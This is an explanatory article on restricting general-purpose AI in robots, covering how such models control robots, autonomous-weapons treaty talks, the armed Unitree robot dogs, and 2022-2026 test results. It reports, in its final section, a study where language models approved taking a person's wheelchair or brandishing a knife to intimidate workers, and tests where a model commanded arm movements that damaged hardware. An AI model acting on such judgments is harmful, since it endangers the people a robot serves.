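# Restricting the use of artificial general intelligence in robots: proposals, enforcement and international competition

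## What it means to put general-purpose AI in a robot

A modern robot's abilities depend largely on its software, which the maker can replace after the sale. A humanoid robot might leave the factory able to carry boxes, then gain the ability to cook, pick locks or plan its own working day through an overnight update. Some policy analysts have therefore proposed keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most capable kind of AI, out of the software that controls robots. Their aim is to prevent a hostile user, or an AI system with goals its developers never intended, from gaining control of millions of robots.

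Laboratories already make changes of this kind. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that writes, programs and operates a computer much as a person does. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (Huxiu 虎嗅网, 2026) relays a post in which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, says that his team made Astra the model behind its robotics framework that day and that scores on all its benchmarks rose to about 99 percent overnight. This is a secondhand account of one team's own tests, but the only change it describes is the new model.

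### The terms

*Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between two older technologies, classical robots such as factory arms, which have little ability to reason, and software agents such as virtual assistants, which can reason but have no bodies. They also admit that the term is partly a marketing device to distinguish recent work from traditional robotics.

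*Narrow AI* is AI built for one kind of task, such as navigation or grasping. Most robots in use today need no more than that, and many need no AI at all. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describes the typical one as a single-purpose unit that repeatedly spray-paints cars or assembles circuit boards.

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model trained broadly enough to do many unrelated tasks, including running a robot. OpenAI's launch video for Astra, one such model, showed it formatting a legal contract. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and a set of paintbrushes and asked it for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) called the result after five iterations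 "astonishingly good".

*AGI* usually means AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can do, but people dispute where the line falls. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). At the launch of OpenAI's Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that it might qualify as AGI, but left it to users to decide (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, saw real progress in Astra but said publicly that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (Information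 Age, *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, 2026).

A rule that bans AGI from robots might already cover a commercial product that people are connecting to robot arms. Under a stricter definition of AGI, it covers nothing yet. This difference in scope is a large part of why the term is hard to use in law.

### From a spoken request to a moving arm

Google's robotics models are a good example of how the parts of a robot's software fit together, because Google sells or lends them separately. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a household task for Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik. A person asks it to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it in the bin.

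The request goes first to a planner. In Google's system this is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), a model that takes in speech and continuous video. It would break the request into steps such as finding the can, grasping it, walking to the shelf and letting go. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner moves the robot only by calling the robot's other software, which a developer lists as "tools". It calls these tools one at a time, much as a chatbot calls a search engine. It then checks the video to see whether the step has succeeded, and repeats the step if the can has slipped. The planner also handles some of the safety work. In Google's tests, it halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear.

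Each step then passes to an action model, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which chooses the movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) shows how a VLA works using RT-2, the 2023 Google model that set the pattern. RT-2 received a picture from the robot's camera and a written instruction, then output a string of eight numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of the numbers gave the gripper's position, three gave its rotation, and one set how wide it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle began again. A simple task could take dozens of rounds. Gemini Robotics 2 does the same kind of job for an entire humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 separate movements, and SiliconANGLE notes that it can shift the robot's center of gravity to make falls less likely.

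A fast low-level controller turns the target position for the hand into electric currents in the motors. It reads the sensors in the joints, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second, compares each joint's angle with its target and corrects the current. On a legged robot it also helps to keep the machine upright when the weight of the can shifts. Nothing at this level represents a watering can or a shelf, and engineers were writing such controllers long before language models existed. The term *robot controller* covers the whole chain of software that turns goals and sensor readings into movement.

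### Where a general-purpose model can enter

The planner is the easiest part of a robot to hand to a general-purpose model, because its work is mostly language and judgment about pictures, which these models already do well. Any developer can access ER 2 over the internet. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, ER 2 steers Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a popcorn snack in response to a spoken request.

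Putting general-purpose AI in the action model matters more, and there are two ways to do it. One is to retrain a general model as a robot model. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new American nonprofit, describes a common method. Developers take a model that already understands images and text, reassign the least-used items in its vocabulary to represent movements, and train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Lee reports that for RT-2, workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. A model retrained this way is called a *robot foundation model*, a large model trained on images, text and robot data that turns plain instructions into robot actions.

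Such a model keeps some of what it learned before it was trained on robot data. Google's researchers set a can of Coca-Cola beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, and it did. Taylor Swift did not appear in the robot data; the model had learned to recognize her from internet data. It is therefore hard to draw a clean line between general-purpose models and robot models, many of which began as general-purpose models.

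The other way is to give an ordinary general-purpose model the camera images and let it choose the movements directly, without retraining it. The Physical AI Safety Institute wrote in mid-2026 that developers were not doing this, because the results were poor. That was out of date by November, when general language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

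A general-purpose model can also write the control code. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* showed developers how to have a model write programs that call a robot's built-in functions. Rao (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* that the general-purpose model Argon taught a Spot robot to throw soda cans into a foot-pedal bin. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin and practiced there, including balancing on three legs, before the robot stepped on the real pedal. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, language models practice each task with a simulated humanoid and may carry only their own notes and code into the scored rounds.

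Code written by a general-purpose model complicates any ban, because the robot may be able to run the working program with no such model connected. A rule that covers only which model is in the robot would then not apply, even though the robot's new skill came from the kind of system the rule was meant to keep out.

### Onboard or in a data center

Large models need more computing power than most robots carry. Google's PaLM-E, the predecessor of RT-2, ran in a data center and sent English commands to a smaller model on the robot. RT-2 worked without the smaller model, but it was too big to run on the robot, so Google ran it remotely and sent numerical movement commands over the network.

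When a robot is operated remotely, commands arrive late, and a lost connection can leave it without instructions in the middle of a task. When the data company Toloka used Astra to choose a two-armed robot's movements, it had to adjust the setup for the delay and paid about $5 for each attempt at a task, as Toropov (2026) reports in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*. Such problems push developers toward *onboard compute*, the processors and memory inside the robot. Google offers a VLA that runs on this hardware, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes it as based on Gemma, the company's family of small models. Developers can also combine the two arrangements by having a large planner in a data center direct a smaller action model on the robot.

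Who can change a robot's model depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model can refuse requests, keep logs and withdraw access. It can also give every connected robot new abilities without sending the robots any files, so the change that worries the analysts could happen without a software update on the robot. Running the model onboard avoids dependence on the host company, but the Physical AI Safety Institute warns that onboard models are harder to secure, because someone with physical access to the robot could hack the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

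A robot with weak onboard hardware is not necessarily simple. Chain of Thought's *Can a language model actually control a robot?* (2026) describes a 3D-printed robot dog that carries only a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and takes spoken instructions through Google's Gemini models over the internet. The processor limits what the robot can run offline, but when it is connected, its capabilities depend mainly on what the remote service provides.

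### What people want these robots for

Much of the demand comes from work that is hard to staff. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (who is credited on Gemini Robotics 2) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry meals, change beds and collect laundry so that the human staff have time for the residents. They also mention hospitals, farming and countries that hope to revive their manufacturing. Perlo and colleagues similarly argue that robots could fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations shrink.

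Factories and warehouses are more immediate settings. Robots already sort goods and move pallets in logistics centers. Mercedes-Benz has tried Apollo 2 on working car lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where it picks metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorts them in the order the line needs. Phoenix New Media (凤凰网), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that, as in the watering-can example, ER tracks the workflow while a newer action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moves the arms and hands. The Mercedes-Benz project is still a proof of concept.

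A single-purpose machine could do any one of these jobs. General-purpose AI appeals commercially because one robot could do many of them, including jobs nobody had in mind when it was built, and a ban would remove that advantage.

Investors had put more than $18.7 billion into companies developing general-purpose AI for robots by mid-2026, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. About $7.9 billion of it went to companies that concentrate on the models, including Skild AI, with up to $2 billion, and Physical Intelligence, co-founded by five roboticists from Google, with $1.07 billion. The other $10.8 billion or so went to humanoid makers such as Figure AI, which build bodies as well as software, so the total overstates spending on robot foundation models alone. But the companies the institute names are all startups, so the total also leaves out what Google, OpenAI or Nvidia spend on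 robotics internally. The institute says dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero" as far as it knows. It is raising money for that work itself, which is a reason to read the comparison with some care.

### Four kinds of limit

A government that wants to restrict such robots can act on the model, the body, the workplace or the country of origin.

A limit on the model forbids certain AI in the controller. It might allow narrow AI in a household humanoid but ban general-purpose models, either throughout the chain or only where the software chooses movements. This limit addresses the worry about updates most directly, but it is also the hardest to check from outside, since two robots with identical hardware can run very different software.

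A limit on physical abilities caps things like speed, strength, reach or battery life. A software update can lift a cap set in code, but not one built into the motors and gears. Physical limits also make a robot less useful, since one too weak to hurt anyone is probably also too weak to help a patient out of bed. Limits on the model and limits on the body are both *capability limits*, because they restrict what a robot can do or run.

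Limits on place restrict where a robot may work without changing the robot itself, for instance by keeping humanoids out of power stations or private homes. They suit cases where the danger comes more from the surroundings than from the robot. They also rely heavily on the owner to keep the robot where it is allowed, because a robot that can walk around a warehouse can generally leave it.

An *origin limit* restricts where a robot, its parts or its software were made. Customs officers can often check this from paperwork, whereas no one can check a neural network's abilities that way. But origin is a poor guide to capability. A pure origin limit would allow a domestic humanoid running Astra but might ban a simple imported robot vacuum. Origin does matter when it determines who sends updates, because a foreign manufacturer that can improve a robot remotely can also disable it or use its cameras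 for other purposes.

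## Limits on armed and autonomous robots before 2025

Governments and companies tried to limit robots well before anyone suggested keeping AGI out of them. Diplomats wanted to restrict weapons that choose their own targets, while robot makers and a few city politicians wanted to keep guns off machines meant for civilian work. Restricting autonomous weapons is closer to restricting AGI in robots because it depends on what the software can do, but the robot makers' efforts show more clearly what can happen after a promise is made.

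### The United Nations talks

The campaign for a ban grew rapidly after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in late 2012. The report warned of weapons that "could select and engage targets without human intervention" and cited experts who expected them within 20 to 30 years. In May 2014, more than eighty states sent representatives to a first expert meeting in Geneva. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

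Supporters have wanted different bans. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons everywhere, including in policing and border control. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). A system that shoots down incoming missiles might be allowed under Türk's version, if its operators know how it will behave.

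The main opponents are the United States, Russia and Israel. They argue that existing humanitarian law, which governs whom armies may attack and how, is enough. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States prefers guidelines and proposed five years of talks toward a non-binding text. The Red Cross replies that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons.

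In November 2026, the CCW's 128 member states had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

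The conference therefore ended without a mandate for a treaty. An expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

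Løvold concludes that states serious about a ban will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as other governments did when they negotiated independent treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. An independent treaty would avoid the Russian and American vetoes. However, it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and they make many of the weapons in question.

### Why such bans are hard to agree and to keep

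The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, predicted much of this a year after the talks began. Crootof defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if no person has to act before it uses lethal force against a specific target. Such weapons already existed, so the campaigners were asking armies to give up equipment they already owned. Israel and Britain had missiles that selected their targets after launch, and China and Russia had sea mines that fired torpedoes without a person choosing the target or the moment.

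Crootof then compared past attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and found eight traits that seem to help a ban succeed. The weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or does not work very well, and armies can achieve the same goal by other means. It also helps if the prohibition is clear and narrow, similar weapons are already regulated, the public is concerned, and enough states commit to the ban, including those that make or use the weapon. Crootof thought that only public concern, in the form of an energetic campaign, favored a ban on autonomous weapons.

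Whether a weapons ban holds seems to depend most on how effective the weapon is and whether anything else can do its job. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to do a particular job. States were fairly willing to give up bombing from balloons, but not bombing from airplanes. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any human operator, which makes them hard to replace. Chemical weapons are one exception. They are useful in combat, yet Crootof counted the ban on them among the most effective in existence.

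A treaty that sets a low threshold for autonomy covers weapons that armies consider necessary, so states will not sign it. They may sign one with a high threshold, but it lets them keep nearly everything the campaigners were worried about. Crootof also cites a paradox noticed by the researcher Nicolas Marsh. Campaigners object to these weapons partly because machines cannot make ethical judgments as humans do, but a ban that applied only to machines with human-level reasoning would single out the ones that presumably could. A ban on AGI in robots deliberately sets its threshold at about that level. Marsh's paradox does not apply to it, because it is motivated by fear of what a very capable machine could do, but it still leaves everything below the threshold unrestricted.

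Even a treaty that defined autonomous weapons perfectly might be impossible to police. Crootof gives the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot. Published reports about it conflicted, and outsiders could not establish how much it did without a human. Only the army that deploys such a machine knows whether a person approves each shot, and the army could presumably change that setting later. Bans on chemicals are easier to police because inspectors can identify a banned chemical themselves.

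Crootof argued that the existing law of war does little to limit research on new weapons or their spread, so states should regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, ideally through a broad treaty to which they could add detailed rules later. Some of Crootof's political analysis is now out of date. Only about five states wanted an outright ban in 2014. Britain, which opposed a ban in 2015, joined France and Germany in 2026 in proposing negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding. But the big producers, the states that mattered most to Crootof's prediction, have hardly changed their positions.

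### The New York bill

A ban on arming robots looks easier to enforce than a ban on autonomy, because people can see whether a robot carries a gun. In early 2021, New York police used a 70-pound Boston Dynamics robot in an operation in the Bronx. The robot was unarmed, but its use caused an outcry on social media. On March 18, two members of the city council, Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson, introduced a bill to stop the police from using or threatening to use armed robots. The bill also covered using a robot "in any manner that is substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury".

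That second clause is well designed. It would cover an unarmed robot that officers used as a weapon, whether a person or a program was steering, so nobody would have to inspect the software. The bill also placed the duty on the police, who decide what a robot does during an operation, rather than on the manufacturer.

Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* recommended the bill as a model for other governments, but the council does not appear to have passed it. Boston Dynamics' terms of service already barred buyers from using the robot to harm or intimidate people. Human Rights Watch called such contracts "a start" but wanted laws as well.

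### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers published an open letter titled *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, China, sells robot dogs for a fraction of the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot.

The letter's only firm promise is that the companies will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that runs them, and will not support others who do. The companies commit to less on customers: they will review buyers' intended uses "when possible" and "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. They say they do not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The letter provides for no inspections or penalties. They ask policymakers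 to prohibit misuse because the companies' own commitment is not enough.

The signatories were responding to people who had armed commercial robots at home and posted the results. The Robot Report notes that signatories had made some of those robots. One was a robot dog from Unitree, which appeared in a video that July firing a weapon, according to Military Times (2022), which doubted whether anyone would keep the letter's pledge. The letter did not bind companies that had not signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that sells to the US and allied governments, said that it would not dictate how those customers used its robots.

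### Armed robot dogs in Chinese exercises

In May 2024, the Chinese army took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* gives their weights as about 15 and 50 kilograms. State television showed a dog with Unitree's name on it leading an infantry team and firing a rifle from its back. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* described it as apparently a consumer product "with a conventional rifle bolted on top". The dog was remote-controlled, so the footage does not show an autonomous weapon.

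Unitree told the NZ Herald that it made its products for civilian use, did not sell to the Chinese military and had no contract or business relationship with "any military-related parties". It is unknown how the army got the robot, but the army would not have needed Unitree's help, since the company was selling similar robot dogs on Amazon.

In April 2025, the army released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", which showed a Unitree Go2 with an automatic rifle. That July, a college in Chongqing posted pictures of a training exercise in which one Unitree dog carried a rifle and another launched a rocket across an athletic field. In August, Unitree said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications.

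The research firm Kharon identified universities as a route by which the robots might have reached the army. At least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licenses for classified defense work, and at least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. Unitree had promised in October 2022 to review its customers' intentions. In December 2022, one customer, North University of China, stated that it was buying Unitree's products for "weapon science and technology".

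No public evidence shows that Unitree has armed a robot or sold one directly to the army, so there is no proof that it broke its main promise. The university sales are some evidence that it broke its weaker promise to review customers, but it promised to do that only "when possible", and the paperwork that mentions weapons came from the buyer, so Unitree may not have seen it. Unitree's failure to answer Kharon's questions is also weak evidence, because China had restricted what people may publish about the military in March 2025, and Austin Wang, a RAND political scientist, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew.

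In November 2023, US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree and tested it. This is the best evidence that a buyer can arm a robot without the manufacturer's help, since Unitree is very unlikely to have been working for the Marines.

An article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that Unitree "isn't really lying". It says the Chinese Communist Party brought the military to Unitree through channels that needed neither a direct order nor the company's consent. If that is right, the pledge was aimed at the wrong organization, because the army would still have its armed robot dogs even if Unitree kept every promise in the letter.

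### The Pentagon listing

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 65 additions, and the list now has 188 names, including the internet company Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with the listed companies took effect that month. The listing does not stop private buyers from importing Unitree's robots. Separate American measures deal with those imports.

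The Pentagon justified the list as a whole, saying in a press release quoted by Baker McKenzie that the update counters China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the army acquires technology from companies, universities and research programs that "appear to be civilian entities". That fits what Kharon found about Unitree's customers. Under the Pentagon's reasoning, Unitree could qualify without ever having armed a robot, so the listing is weak evidence that the company broke its pledge. Electrek (2026), writing about BYD, complained that the designation came "without published evidence".

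### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The Unitree case shows how little control a maker has over a robot suited to both civilian and military work once it has sold it. Unitree cannot remove a rifle that a buyer has mounted on one of its robots. A company that hosts a robot's AI model remotely has more control because it can still withdraw access.

Detection is harder, however. The world learned about the armed dogs because state television filmed the rifle and the logo. If the army had replaced the human operator in the 2024 exercise with software that chose the targets, the pictures could have looked the same. A general-purpose model in a robot's controller has no visible sign like the rifle, and a ban on it would face the SGR-A1 problem in millions of ordinary machines.

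Disagreement about whether a ban is needed at all has held up the Geneva talks for twelve years. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, an American research organization, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) considered limits on AGI in robots. They cited Crootof's article and warned of the same two obstacles, reaching agreement and verifying compliance. By Crootof's criteria, a ban on AGI in robots has one advantage over a ban on autonomous weapons, in that narrow AI can substitute for AGI in many single jobs, though not in a robot meant to do them all.

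## Tests of robots run by general-purpose models, 2022 to 2026

The benefits lost and the danger prevented by a ban on AGI in robots depend on how much a general-purpose model adds that narrow AI cannot. Researchers have been testing this since 2022. At first, the models mostly contributed common sense about which step to take next. By September 2026, a general-purpose model that chose the robot's movements itself had beaten every specialized robot model on a public leaderboard, although it still failed in more than three-quarters of its attempts.

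### From choosing skills to choosing movements

In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model helped choose the robot's actions but did not control its motors directly. The robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, already had a library of skills such as picking up a sponge. The language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step toward a person's request. A second model, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two estimates, ran the skill with the highest product and repeated the process. The second estimate helped prevent the robot from attempting sensible steps that it could not carry out, such as fetching a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that had none.

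Google tested SayCan, which controls a robot by choosing from a library of skills, on 101 instructions. SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 percent of them and completed the sequence for 74 percent. It could not do anything that required a skill outside the library.

RT-2 (2023) needed no library because it produced the movements itself. Google reported that it succeeded in 62 percent of trials involving objects and settings missing from its robot data, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, RT-1, which did not start from a large web-trained model. The internet data helped RT-2 use the movements it already knew in more situations, but did not teach it new ones.

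### Gemini Robotics

Google's next models improved the robots' movements. The first Gemini Robotics could fold origami and pack a snack into a Ziploc bag, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google had trained it mostly on one type of two-armed robot but showed it running others. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes that autumn's successor, which could learn from recordings of many kinds of robot. Parada reports that by July 2026 Google could adapt its onboard model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A rule that applied to particular robots would therefore be hard to keep up to date with the software.

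According to Google's figures, the success of Gemini Robotics 2, released that July, depended heavily on the robot's hand. With a two-fingered gripper, the model succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time. With a five-fingered hand, it sealed a ziplock bag only 40 percent of the time. *Gemini Robotics 2*, by the software company eesel AI, collects these figures and quotes Google's admission that work with several fingers "remains challenging".

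The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, has its own weaknesses. Hansen and Xu tested whether it could watch a video of a task and tell which fifth of the work the robot had reached. It was right 57.4 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. A robot that misjudges its progress may well repeat work or stop early. The model was much better at finding the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy.

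Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page claims "human-level dexterity", which the company still described as a goal in July. This is advertising copy, so the 40 percent result on the ziplock bag is a better guide until someone outside Google tests the new model.

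### Frontier models that move the arm themselves

Google trained all of these action models on robot data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could control a robot without such training. At each turn, they gave the model three camera views and the positions of the robot's two arms, and it returned a new target for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometry software then calculated the joint angles. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, and compared it with the 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

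| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra, success | DM0.5, success |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra had the highest average score, by a narrow margin, because it could handle tasks that nobody had prepared a robot for. The open-ended tasks come without demonstrations to train on, which explains why the specialized models did so badly on them. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60 percent of attempts, while no specialized model succeeded in more than 1 percent. Astra built a tower in only 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best specialized model. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the other models did not, so its lead on the average does not prove much, and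 the pattern across types of task is more convincing.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.88 percent of the time with the same setup. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.5 would probably have concluded that language models could not control robot arms, but the next model could. Regulators who wait for a clear warning may therefore not get one.

When Zhang and colleagues moved Astra from simulated arms to real ones, it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware, and they stopped after 33 recorded trials. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) recount this in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* and describe their own larger test on a real two-armed robot. They added software that limited how far an arm could move in one action, and gave nine general-purpose models six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts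 per task and at most 40 actions per attempt.

The best models scored 45 to 48 percent, but these scores include credit for partial progress, and the models rarely finished a task. Stacking bowls was an exception: the five stronger models succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not the gripper held a bowl, so the stronger models learned to check by lifting. No model stood both bottles upright in any of 180 attempts, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach. In another attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid, and it shot out of reach.

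Leet and colleagues also estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. This trend is a poor basis for long-range projections because it covers only four months, the score cannot exceed 100 percent, and GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts, including its own. The lowest cost of completing one step of a task fell by a factor of 6.2 over the same period, which may matter more in practice.

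### How much depends on the connection

The same model can perform very badly or very well depending on how developers connect it to the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which six frontier models had to move a simulated gripper with one command per turn and no prepared skills. They succeeded between 0 and 44 percent of the time. The survey also describes a real robot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that put objects into containers in 89 percent of attempts, compared with 39 percent for a specialized model trained on 164 demonstrations of these tasks. In another test, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve real tasks, compared with 30 for the same type of specialized model. Only the Claude system could recover from robot errors, but it still succeeded in 94 trials with that feature switched off.

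*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests the connection more systematically. The researchers let Astra study the training demonstrations and write notes and code for its own use before the test. They also allowed it up to ten times as many steps as RoboDojo's rules permit. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9 percent, but an attempt took more than three hours on average, which is too slow for warehouse work.

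The team then paired Astra with a specialized model, π0.5, which on its own succeeded at 6.9 percent of RoboDojo attempts. When Astra only set goals for π0.5, the rate was 5.8 percent, so Astra's planning did not help. When Astra could also inspect and correct movements before the robot made them, the rate rose to 25.8 percent, and with notes from the demonstrations it reached 54.2 percent. A rule that allowed general-purpose models to plan but not to choose movements would have blocked nearly all of this improvement. It would also have been easy to evade, since a developer could describe Astra's corrections as supervision. These results cover one benchmark and one specialized model, and planning may well help more in a busy home.

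Astra's results on eight real robots, with a person holding an emergency stop, depended mostly on the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It also walked a Unitree G1 humanoid to a target in 3 of 3 trials by sending commands to the manufacturer's walking software. Because that software comes with the robot, a general-purpose model needs little ability to control balance to use a humanoid.

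### Project Fetch and robots that AI only programs

Language models seem better at writing a robot's software than at controlling the robot directly. Leet and colleagues summarize an Anthropic study of twelve models in which direct control was improving but still less reliable than having the model write code, or train and direct other robot software.

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much its model Claude helped people who were not robotics experts make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. It randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams and gave only one team access to Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to retrieve the ball autonomously.

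Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest connection method and needed a hint from the organizers. That team was faster at some other jobs, including writing the program to steer the dog. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, and some of it was a distraction. It also told its dog to walk at one meter per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five meters away, and an organizer had to grab the dog.

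The experiment was very small, with eight people working for one day. They also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow most people.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in the follow-up *Project Fetch*, tested Claude without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed an opening prompt and approved Claude's commands. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Claude Opus 4.1, the model from the original experiment, had been unable to connect to the dog on its own. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked it roughly towards home, but lacked the control to bring it back. A more experienced roboticist at Anthropic did program the dog to fetch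 it.

Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, and attributes their progress to general improvements. A regulator who monitored only the companies that build robot models would therefore have missed this progress.

On this evidence, the case for restricting AI that only writes robot software is considerably weaker than the case for restricting AI that runs the robot. People without Claude completed most of the same work within a day, so for these tasks the model saved time more than it enabled new work. A restriction would also affect every engineer who uses a coding assistant, and a finished program doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it. In favor of a restriction, having AI write the software is currently more reliable than having it control the robot directly, it works on off-the-shelf robots, and a ban limited to the robot's controller might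 miss it. The case for restricting code-writing would be stronger if models began to write the low-level movement software that Project Fetch left alone.

### Tests of what the models will agree to

In a study published in 2025, Andrew Hundt, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues asked several language models whether various robot tasks were acceptable. The models widely approved of a robot taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Some also accepted tasks such as brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. The study showed that a model suitable for conversation could still be unfit to run a care robot. However, it tested the models' written judgments, so it did not establish that a robot would have carried out the tasks, and the models are now old.

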